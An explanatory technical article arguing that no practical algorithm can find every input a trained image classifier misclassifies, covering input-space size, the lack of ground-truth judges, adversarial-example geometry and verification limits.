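# Why no practical algorithm can find every input on which a trained classifier is wrong

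## What does it mean to find every input a classifier gets wrong?

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts emails into two classes, and a car's camera software may sort traffic signs into dozens. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all of them are wrong on some inputs. An engineer who had the complete set of those inputs could block them, retrain on them, or decide not to use the classifier at all. But for a network that takes thousands of numbers as input, no practical procedure can find the complete set. There are too many inputs to try, no written rule defines which outputs are wrong, exact search is computationally hard, and sampling leaves nearly all inputs untested.

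### A classifier and its training

For example, Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, with 6,000 in each of 10 classes. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. To a computer, each image is therefore a row of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers, and it comes with a label such as "automobile" or "frog".

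Training uses 50,000 of these images. The network starts with arbitrary weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A training program feeds it labelled images, measures how far its outputs are from the labels (the "loss"), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the network labels most training images correctly. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) treats the way people label images as a function, and describes the trained network as another function that approximates it from a finite number of examples. Nothing guarantees that the two functions agree on other images.

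Many of these networks are ReLU networks, which compute in layers. Each layer takes the numbers h from the layer before it, forms weighted sums, and replaces every negative result with zero:

h_new = max(0, W·h + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the operation max(0, z). The last layer omits ReLU and gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. With its two inputs set to 1 and 0, the weighted sums are 5 and −1, ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and a final weighted sum gives −5. Large networks do the same with many more weights. Since they use only weighted sums and ReLU, the function they compute is piecewise linear, which means its graph is made of flat pieces that meet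 at creases.

The remaining 10,000 images, which were not used in training, form the test set. Suppose the classifier gets 9,500 of them right. Its test accuracy is then 95%, and the engineer has found 500 inputs it gets wrong.

Other errors lie very close to inputs that the classifier gets right. An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Huang's team took automobile images that a highly trained CIFAR-10 network classified correctly, and their program found slightly altered versions that the network labelled as a bird, a frog, an airplane or a horse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that an effective method for making adversarial examples dates from 2013 and that such examples are widespread across network designs and applications.

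"Slightly" needs a number. The perturbation ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of it, for instance

B(x, ε) = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}.

With ε = 8, each of the 3,072 values can independently move up or down by as much as 8 of the 255 steps. The resulting "ball" is a box, though it would be round if distance were Euclidean. The working assumption is that a person would give every image in a small enough ball the same label.

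### The legal set and the failing set

Write f(x) for the class that the classifier assigns to x, and y(x) for the correct class, or ground truth, which for photographs comes from human judgement. Write L for the legal set: the inputs for which a correct class exists and a correct answer is required. The failing set is then

F = {x in L : f(x) ≠ y(x)}.

Someone has to choose L first, because F depends on it. A CIFAR-10 classifier will put even a picture of pure noise, with all 3,072 values drawn at random, in one of its ten classes, since it has no other outputs. If noise lies outside L, that answer is neither right nor wrong. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), point out that ordinary software has the same gap, since compilers have undefined behaviour for some inputs. If L includes noise, none of the ten classes is correct and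 every answer counts as an error. Almost every list of 3,072 random numbers looks like noise, so F would include nearly everything, and the engineer would learn nothing from it about this particular classifier. An eleventh class, "none of these", gives noise a correct answer, but someone must then decide how blurred a picture of a frog can be before it belongs in that class.

For some networks, the set of legal inputs is easy to define. The networks in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that is a standard benchmark for checking neural networks, take only five numbers as input, so engineers can state a range for each. No such ranges exist for photographs. Goodfellow and Papernot describe the legal set as the inputs that one would like the model to classify correctly, and note that it is often much larger than the test set. The set is larger still when security matters, because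 an attacker need not use ordinary photographs.

### Five tasks that go by one name

People use "finding the failures" to mean at least five different tasks. The two-input network from Marzari and colleagues is small enough to illustrate all of them. They require its output to be non-negative whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1, so any such pair of inputs that gives a negative output is a failure. They then restrict each input to steps of 0.01, which leaves 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs.

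| Task | Question | Answer for the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What is one failing input? | (1, 0) |
| Deciding | Does any failing input exist? | Yes |
| Counting | How many are there? | 8,951 of 10,201 |
| Listing | Which ones are they? | All 8,951 points, or regions that cover exactly those points |
| Recognising | Is this input, which has just arrived, a failing one? | Run the network once and look at the sign |

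One failing input is enough to prove that F is not empty. If a search finds none, F could still contain inputs the search missed, so deciding that F is empty requires ruling out every legal input. This takes a complete verifier, a program that returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

A verifier also gives the same yes-or-no answer for a network that violates a requirement in a tiny corner of its input space and one that violates it nearly everywhere. Counting the failing inputs shows the difference. For the small network, the failing share is 8,951 / 10,201 (about 87.7%). This share treats all inputs as equally likely, which real inputs are not. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* (2019), Mangal, Nori and Orso propose weighting inputs by how often they occur. They consider a check of all inputs unnecessary and suggest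 it might be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. That standard is sensible for accidental failures but poor when an attacker deliberately picks the unlikely inputs.

Listing means producing F, the set of failing inputs, itself. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a separate problem, stated for safe inputs but with a note that the same definition works for unsafe ones. A list can consist of regions instead of individual inputs. In the paper's two-input example, two rectangles make up the whole safe area. One exact method builds such a list by solving many decision problems. It uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any failure, and then whether it contains any correct answer. If the box contains both, the method cuts it in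 half and repeats the checks on each half. It stops when every box contains only failures or only correct answers, and the all-failing boxes together make up F. This takes many verifier calls, each of them potentially slow, and Marzari and colleagues concede that the method is impractical for even moderately large networks. Listing is at least as hard as counting, because anyone with an exact list of regions can add up their sizes. Knowing that a list is complete also requires having decided that no input outside it fails.

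Recognising an error means deciding, when a single input arrives, whether the classifier gets it wrong. This is trivial for the small network because the requirement is a written rule about the output, but a photograph comes with no such rule. With a perfect recogniser for photographs and only two classes, an engineer could reverse the classifier's answer whenever the recogniser raised an alarm, and the combined system would never be wrong on a legal input. This is consistent with NIST's description of detecting adversarial examples as being as difficult as building a defence against them. NIST also cites work that got past ten detection methods.

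Finding every input a classifier gets wrong means listing all of them. Finding some is routine. A complete list is possible in principle for digital images of a fixed size, because there are finitely many, and a program with the correct answers and unlimited time could check each one. The claim is that no practical algorithm can produce such a list, where "practical" means within the time and memory that someone could supply. A year in a large data centre would count as practical, but a computation that takes longer than the universe has existed would not.

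The claim is also about large trained networks in general, and exceptions are easy to construct. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) includes a toy network with four inputs for which an existing method identified the exact failing regions, although the paper calls the exact problem computationally prohibitive in general. The failing set is also easy to describe for a classifier that answers "frog" to everything, because it consists of all the legal inputs that are not frogs.

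### "At least" and "at most"

In a June 2017 blog post, Goodfellow and Papernot, who study attacks on machine learning, distinguish testing from verification. They define testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving convincing reasons to believe that it will behave correctly across a wide range of situations. They mainly argue that finding n failing inputs through testing shows only that at least n exist, while a guarantee requires reasonable confidence that at most n exist.

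A line of set notation shows how wide the gap is. Let T be the legal inputs that the engineer has tested, and let bars stand for the number of members in a set. Then

|F ∩ T| ≤ |F| ≤ |F ∩ T| + |L \ T|.

The left side is the number of failures found. The right side adds the number of untested legal inputs, because they could all fail too. For the classifier with 500 errors on 10,000 test images, the failing set has at least 500 members and at most 500 plus the number of untested inputs in L.

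Statistics can bound the error rate for inputs that come from the same source as the test set. Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledge this, but say the guarantees from statistical learning theory are often too conservative for engineers to use. They worry about attackers, who can send inputs unlike those in the test set. A model may withstand a method of making adversarial examples that takes little computation and still fail against one that takes more. Later experience supports their concern. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against relatively weak attacks until stronger ones broke them, and mentions one group that circumvented 13 defences.

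The post connects this to a remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." This wording comes from a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, whose report, *Software Engineering Techniques*, was edited by Buxton and Randell (1970). *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) reaches the same conclusion by considering a machine at his university that had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A sample would cover a negligible fraction of them and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the circuit's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

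That advice carries over to neural networks only in part. A multiplier is specified to output the product of its inputs, and an engineer designed its parts to do that. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra (1970) wanted programmers to give up on proving "arbitrary, given programs" correct and to write programs that lend themselves to proof. A trained classifier is an arbitrary, given program, because nobody composed its weights with a proof in mind.

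Researchers have still tried to use the internal structure, and the post describes their progress up to 2017. Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 system handled a single hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units. The system by Huang and colleagues worked on large image classifiers, but according to the post it relied on assumptions, such as that only some hidden units matter for a given input, and could miss adversarial examples that violated them. Reluplex, introduced in 2017, was faster because it exploited the piecewise linear structure of ReLU networks. Goodfellow and Papernot considered the whole field to be in its infancy.

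All of these tools checked whether the class stays constant in a neighbourhood of one known point. According to the post, this approach has two limits. First, nobody can list all the points around which the class should stay constant, because nobody can foresee every natural input. Second, the neighbourhoods are somewhat arbitrary. Researchers choose small balls because people agree that everything inside has the same class, but the true region is presumably larger and has an irregular shape that is hard to specify. For example, a photograph of a car shifted one pixel to the left is still a photograph of a car, but many of its values may have changed by far more than 8 steps, which would put it outside the ball.

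Faster verifiers do not remove either limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, although its benchmarks include a network with 138 million parameters. Their example of a benchmark is one classifier of handwritten digits and 100 input images, each with its own distance threshold and time limit. A verifier that solved every instance would establish how the classifier behaves within the set distance of each of those 100 images, but not how it behaves on other images of digits.

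## Why can the inputs not be checked one by one?

Running the classifier on every possible image would work in principle, but there are far too many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, which gives

256³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁷³⁹⁸

different images, because 3,072 × log₁₀ 256 ≈ 7,398.1. Many classifiers take images of 224 × 224 pixels. Those have 150,528 values, and 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ is about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷.

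Suppose a data centre has a million chips, each running the network on a million images per second. In a year it could check about 3 × 10¹⁹ images, enough to try every setting of 8 of the 3,072 values (just under three pixels) while the rest of the image stays fixed. At the same rate, the 2⁵⁴ multiplications that Dijkstra considered hopeless would take about five hours. Faster hardware has made problems of that size feasible, but it makes almost no difference to the problem of checking every image.

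If every atom in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰ of them) were a computer that checked 10¹⁸ images per second, and they all ran for 10¹⁸ seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, they would check about 10¹¹⁶ images. That is enough to check every colour image of 4 × 4 pixels, but not every one of 5 × 5 pixels.

Most of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ images look like noise, and an engineer can leave noise out of the legal set, but far too many images remain to check one by one. In the perturbation ball of 8 steps around a single photograph, each value can stay as it is or move by up to 8 steps in either direction. This gives each value up to 17 options, so the ball holds up to 17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Values near 0 or 255 have fewer options, but never fewer than nine, so the ball always holds at least 10²⁹³¹ images. If people would give all these images the same label as the photograph, they all belong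 to the legal set.

| Inputs to check | How many | Universe-sized budgets needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 × 32 colour images | 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 10⁷²⁸² |
| All 224 × 224 colour images | 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ | 10³⁶²³⁹¹ |
| One 32 × 32 image, each value changed by at most 8 steps | up to 10³⁷⁸⁰ | 10³⁶⁶⁴ |
| One 32 × 32 image, each value changed by at most 1 step | up to 10¹⁴⁶⁶ | 10¹³⁵⁰ |

### The list would be too long to write down

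Any algorithm that lists every failing input needs at least one step to write each entry, so it takes at least as many steps as there are failing inputs. This limit applies even to algorithms that do not check inputs one at a time. A verifier, for example, can rule out a whole region at once, although exact search of this kind is computationally hard. It would still have to write out every failing input.

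Suppose that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ images within the ball fails. Random testing would in practice never find one, yet the list for this one photograph could have 10²⁷⁸⁰ entries. The list would fit in the universe at one entry per atom only if fewer than one in 10³⁷⁰⁰ images in a full-sized ball failed. Picking a failing image at random would then be less likely than winning 460 lotteries with one ticket in each, at odds of one in 100 million per lottery.

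The list of images on which a classifier fails is probably rarely short. *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a continuous network scores one class strictly higher than all others at some point, it gives the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of that point. Nearly all networks in use are continuous, so a failing input normally sits inside a small region of failing inputs, as long as the correct class does not change there.

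The lemma sets no minimum size for the region, which could be narrower than one pixel step and contain a single digital image. But even a narrow region can contain too many failing images to list. If 300 of an image's 3,072 values can each move one step up or down, in any combination, without correcting the classifier's wrong answer, then the classifier fails on at least 3³⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³ images.

### Could a short description replace the list?

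The phrase "even numbers" exactly describes an infinite set. A short rule might similarly describe the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. The length argument does not rule this out, since it applies only to lists that name each input.

A usable description of the failing set F would let someone take any image and work out whether it belongs to F. It must therefore specify the border of the legal set and, for every image inside it, contain enough information to tell whether the classifier's answer is right. The one-line definition of F, together with the file of classifier weights, is in one sense a short description, but an engineer can't use it because nobody has a written formula for y, the correct class of each legal photograph.

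An exact description of a photo classifier's failures would amount to a perfect recogniser of its wrong answers. An engineer could use it to make a two-class classifier perfect, or to withhold every wrong answer from a ten-class one. The description therefore contains much of the knowledge that training was supposed to provide but provided only approximately.

Most sets of images also have no short description. There are 2^(8 × 10¹²) different one-terabyte files, but a ball of 10³⁷⁸⁰ images has 2^(10³⁷⁸⁰) subsets, so almost none of the subsets can be described in a file of that size. The set of images a network gets wrong depends on the particular network and task, so it could be one of the exceptions. It would need the network's mistakes to follow a pattern, and nothing in training ensures that they do.

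### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

If all failing inputs lay together in an unusual region of the input space, an engineer could block that region without knowing exactly what was in it. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task where the location of the errors can be determined mathematically. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, half from a sphere of radius 1 and half from a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The set of legal inputs and their correct answers are both known exactly.

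"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers that was trained on 50 million points and made no errors on 20 million new random points. But searches that started from a random point on the inner sphere and followed the network's gradient along the surface did find errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

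Their proof that errors must lie this close for any classifier with a small, fixed failure rate goes as follows.

1. Let E be the part of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be the share of the sphere that E covers. The aim is to find out how far E can stay from a typical point.
2. The best case is a cap, meaning all points above a certain height on the sphere. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how little a set of given size can spread into its surroundings. Any other arrangement of the same errors puts them at least as close to the average point.
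3. In n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a single coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size. For n = 500 this is 0.045. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction counts as "up". Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.
4. A cap with share μ must then begin at a height of about α/√n, where α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 1%, α is 2.33 and the height is 0.104. A typical point has a height near 0, so it is only about 0.1 away from the cap.

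On an ordinary globe, a polar cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a latitude of 78.5 degrees, far from most places. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same share of the surface begins only 6 degrees from the equator.

As the failure rate falls, the maximum average distance to the nearest error grows only slowly. The same formula gives a maximum of about 0.23 for one error in 10 million inputs and 0.41 for one in 10²⁰. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. Wherever they could measure the failure rate, the average distance was close to the theorem's maximum.

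The theorem assumes that inputs are distributed uniformly over the sphere and that the failure rate is above zero. Under those conditions, blocking a neighbourhood of the errors would also block most correctly classified inputs.

### From spheres to images

Other researchers have extended the argument to more general data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). They take any classifier and any class c that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. U is the highest density that the images of class c reach anywhere, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. A random image of class c is then either wrong already, or can be pushed into another class by a change of Euclidean length at most ε, with probability at least

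1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this corrected form, since the original statement has a typo. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, a change of length 1 is a root-mean-square change of 4.6 per value on a scale from 0 to 255.

This theorem covers even a perfect classifier, in which case the change moves the image across a true border between classes. A related theorem by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, summarised by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, is closer to the result for the spheres. It assumes a classifier with some errors and shows that, for strongly concentrated distributions, most correctly classified inputs lie near a misclassified one. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric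 Inequalities* (2025) describes the common idea geometrically. When a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube is divided into a few sizeable parts, most points lie near a part other than their own.

One objection is that photographs do not fill the cube evenly. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, and U is enormous. To estimate the size of that part, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. For 32 × 32 photographs of vegetable seeds, the box for the average class filled about exp(−0.80 × 3,072), or 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, of the cube. The estimate is rough, because they needed dozens of altered copies of each photograph to get enough data. But with U at 10¹⁰⁶⁷, the formula guarantees nothing until the change reaches about half the full brightness range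 per value. Real attacks in their experiments typically needed between a quarter of a step and two and a half steps.

So the theorem does not explain why real classifiers fail so close to real photographs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that is probably not enough to explain practical adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues had already constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone did not force its errors to be that close.

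Dimension alone is not the cause either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged, relative to the size of the image. They also found that CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of values. They attribute the difference largely to the greater variety of the photographs.

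In practice, it still takes a smaller change to fool a network when the images are larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to four sizes, trained 192 networks on three collections, and measured the smallest change that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust networks fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for AI-generated images. If the larger images had only repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, the theoretical limit would have stayed the same. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

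In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell offer an explanation that suits crowded data better. If photographs lie near a low-dimensional surface, most directions lead off that surface. For example, a 50-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space leaves 3,022 directions in which the training set has hardly any examples. A network can therefore classify points on the surface well and still misclassify points just off it.

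Recent measurements are consistent with this. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the nearest point where the class changes, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The boundary generally stayed close in all of these directions and in random directions between them. With ordinary training, even the change needed to reach the boundary in the 50th direction was hard to see. Errors near a photograph therefore seem to fill broad regions, too large to be covered by a short list. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial examples, moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter, but did not remove it.

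### Stable classifiers that training does not find

One line of code can classify every point on the two spheres correctly, by computing the input's length and answering "inner" if it is below 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) comes close to this from examples alone. It uses the distances between training points, since two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. Its classifier makes almost no errors, even on adversarial inputs, after training on a modest amount of data.

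Gilmer and colleagues tested a network capable of classifying every input correctly. It squares weighted sums of the inputs, so its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. Training on an unlimited supply of points brought every coefficient into that range. With one million training points, most coefficients ended up outside it, but the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. For a typical point, the effects of the coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. Even when the network started from a perfect solution, errors appeared after 1,000 training steps, because training lowers the average loss and does not directly minimize the worst-case loss.

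Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, show how slow training can be even when it approaches the right answer. Their network has two neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1, so the most stable boundary is at 0. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the boundary toward 0, but the gap remaining after t steps is proportional to 1/ln t. In about a tenth of successful runs, getting within 0.01 of 0 would take something like e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³ steps. They consider it highly improbable that larger networks do better, but their proof covers only this network.

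Small changes to the input can also change a network's answer before training begins. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove this for convolutional networks, a common design for images, with random weights and smooth versions of ReLU. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step on the input changes the network's answer. For a typical input x with d values, the step's length is on the order of ‖x‖/√d. At 3,072 values, 1/√d is 1.8%, though the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified.

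Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove a more general limit. For any distance ε, however small, they construct classification problems on which, given enough data, every network of a fixed size is very likely to be either inaccurate or unstable. A network is unstable if changing at most two input values by less than ε can make it wrong near some of the data. An accurate and stable network does exist for each of these problems, but its size has to depend on the data. They also prove that there are networks that nearly minimise a standard training objective but that no randomised algorithm can compute with a probability above one half. Both theorems concern specially constructed problems, and neither shows that photographs behave this way. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that instability may be curable, but not by training a ReLU network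 whose size is fixed in advance.

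## How would a search know that an output is wrong?

A search for failing inputs needs a judge, meaning a person, program or rule that can tell whether the classifier's answer to each input is right. For photographs, the judge cannot be a written rule. If someone could write down how to tell a frog from a cat using the 3,072 numbers that encode a photograph, engineers would use that rule instead of training a network.

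More computing power does not help identify wrong outputs, since a machine that could run the classifier on every possible image would still have no correct labels to compare the outputs with.

### A complete error-finder would be a perfect classifier

The trick of reversing a two-class classifier's answer at every alarm can be written as a formula. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer, 0 or 1, and let the recogniser's output e(x) be 1 if f(x) is wrong and 0 if it is right. The combined classifier is then

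g(x) = f(x) if e(x) = 0, and g(x) = 1 − f(x) if e(x) = 1.

Suppose f is a classifier with two classes, and e is a procedure that recognises every input on which f is wrong. Let g be the classifier that runs both and switches f's answer to the other class whenever e detects an error. Then g is right on every legal input and takes hardly longer to run than f and e. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can recognise the errors of f by comparing the two classifiers' answers. Recognising every error is therefore as hard as classifying perfectly.

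The argument also covers imperfect error-finders, because g is wrong on exactly the inputs where e is mistaken. Suppose f is right 95% of the time. An error-finder that never flags an error is then mistaken on 5% of inputs, and any error-finder that is mistaken less often makes g more accurate than f.

When an alarm flags a wrong output from a ten-class classifier, nine classes remain possible, so the system can only withhold the answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses an ideal alarm, which lets the system withhold its wrong answers first, as the benchmark for classifiers that may abstain. With this alarm, a classifier with accuracy a could answer a share a of all inputs without error. If it had to answer a larger share c, its accuracy on those would be a/c. At a = 95%, it could answer 95% of inputs without error, or 98% of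 them with an accuracy of 96.9%.

The difference between two classes and ten disappears if the error-finder works for any classifier, not just for f. An engineer could then apply it to ten classifiers that each give the same answer for every input, one always "airplane", another always "automobile", and so on. For any legal photograph, it would report an error for nine of them, and the remaining one would give the correct class.

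None of this proves that perfect classification is impossible, only that finding every error is no easier.

### Counting errors without labels

Estimating how many answers are wrong might be easier than identifying them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers the case where an engineer has labelled data from one source, such as the training photographs, but only unlabelled data from the target, where the classifier will be used.

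Their theorem assumes that the engineer knows everything about the source, including its labels, and how often each input occurs in the target. Even so, the engineer can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about how source and target differ, determines the probability of each label for each target input. Someone who knew those probabilities would also know the best possible predictor, which picks the most likely label for each input.

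Suppose that two ways of labelling the target, A and B, both fit everything the engineer knows but differ on some inputs. Consider a classifier that answers 0 on inputs where label 1 is more likely under A than under B, and 1 on inputs where it is less likely. Its error rate is higher under A than under B. The engineer has the same data in both cases, so the engineer cannot calculate which error rate is the true one.

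The obstacle here is missing information, and unlimited computing time would not remove it. But the theorem requires a method that works for every classifier without assumptions about the change. Two common assumptions each make the estimate possible:

- Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps the same label probabilities, and the target contains no inputs that the source lacks.
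- Under label shift, the mix of classes changes, but each class looks the same as before.

Unlabelled data cannot show which assumption is true. Suppose half the patients at one hospital are ill, and 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have a shadow on their X-ray. A classifier that calls every patient with a shadow ill is wrong for 20% of patients. At a second hospital, only 36% of X-rays show a shadow, which is consistent with either assumption. If patients with the same X-ray result are as likely to be ill as at the first hospital (covariate shift), the classifier is wrong for 17% of patients. If illness is rarer but shadows are still found in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy (label shift), it is wrong for 28%.

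Garg's team nevertheless proposed a heuristic that often works. Most classifiers turn their final scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and engineers treat the largest of these as the classifier's confidence. The method, Average Thresholded Confidence, has three steps:

1. Compute the confidence (or a related measure, entropy) for each labelled source image.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of source images below it equals the classifier's error rate on the source.
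3. Report the share of target images below the same threshold as the estimated error rate on the target.

With the entropy measure and rescaled confidences, the estimate differed from the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected variants of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The average error was 2.9 points on a new set of CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.9 points on artificially corrupted ones.

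The method can succeed because only the total has to be right. Some correct answers fall below the threshold and some errors lie above it, and the estimate is exact when the two groups are the same size. Step 2 makes them equal on the source, and blurring the images or collecting new ones apparently leaves them roughly equal. But when the target contained subtypes of a class that were missing from the training data, the estimate's average miss rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the benchmark. Even an exact total does not show which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

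Later methods have improved the estimates but still need assumptions. *ALSA* (2025) reports more accurate estimates from using the network's scores before they are converted into confidences. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes existing approaches as primarily heuristics based on the outputs of the model being evaluated, which become less reliable as the data change. Its own method adds evidence from a second, more general model.

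### Detecting altered inputs

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting whether someone has altered an image is closely linked to working out what the image shows, although detection also looks easier.

A detector, in this setting, is a classifier with one extra output, "reject". It is robust on a photograph x at distance ε if it classifies x itself correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of x. An ordinary classifier has no "reject" output, so to be robust it must classify all those images correctly. Tramèr shows how to turn any detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Given an image z, the new classifier works as follows:

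1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector does not reject, and return the class that it gives to that image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose that z lies within ε/2 of a photograph x on which the detector is robust. If the detector gives z a class, that class is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search in step 2 will find an image, since x is within ε/2 of z and the detector does not reject x. The search may find a different image w, but w is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x. The detector did not reject w, so it must have classified w correctly. The new classifier therefore gives the right answer in both cases.

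Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε.

Tramèr then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For each one, he compared the robustness its developers had reported at some distance with that of the best known robust classifier at half that distance. In 12 cases, the reported figures implied a classifier far better than any known. For instance, Miller and colleagues had reported in 2019 that their CIFAR-10 detector withstood attacks of Euclidean length 2.9 on 75% of images. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known one reached 30%. According to Tramèr, the main reason for such figures is that most developers had tried only a fixed set of attacks and none designed to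 get past their particular detector. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors.

Tramèr presents the theorem as a reason to scrutinize the 12 reports more closely, which seems fair. It does not prove that any of them was false, or that good detectors cannot exist. Step 2 searches an astronomically large ball of images, and Tramèr considers this search intractable when the detector is a neural network, so a fast robust detector could exist even if no fast robust classifier does. The reports are still suspicious because allowing slow computation has not so far led to robust classifiers. Adversarial training already gets every altered CIFAR-10 training image right, and seems to be held back by a lack of data. The construction needs no extra data, so a detector as good as reported would amount to a breakthrough in classification that its developers had not noticed.

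The factor of two also fits detectors and classifiers whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed. A detector with guaranteed robustness to changes of 8 steps per pixel value covered 37% of CIFAR-10 images, and a classifier with guaranteed robustness to 4 steps covered 39%.

### Substitutes for the correct answer

Since nobody has a perfect judge, engineers use imperfect ones, and each overlooks certain failures.

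| Judge | What counts as an error | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The answer differs from the label | Errors on unlabelled inputs, and errors that match a wrong label |
| Agreement between models | Two models give different answers | Errors that the models share |
| Invariance | The answer changes when the input changes slightly | Inputs that the classifier gets wrong together with all their neighbours |
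| Written rule | The output breaks the rule | Errors that the rule does not cover |

A written rule is exact but usually covers little. The rule for the small two-input network required only that the output not be negative, so an output of 5 would pass even if the right value were 3.

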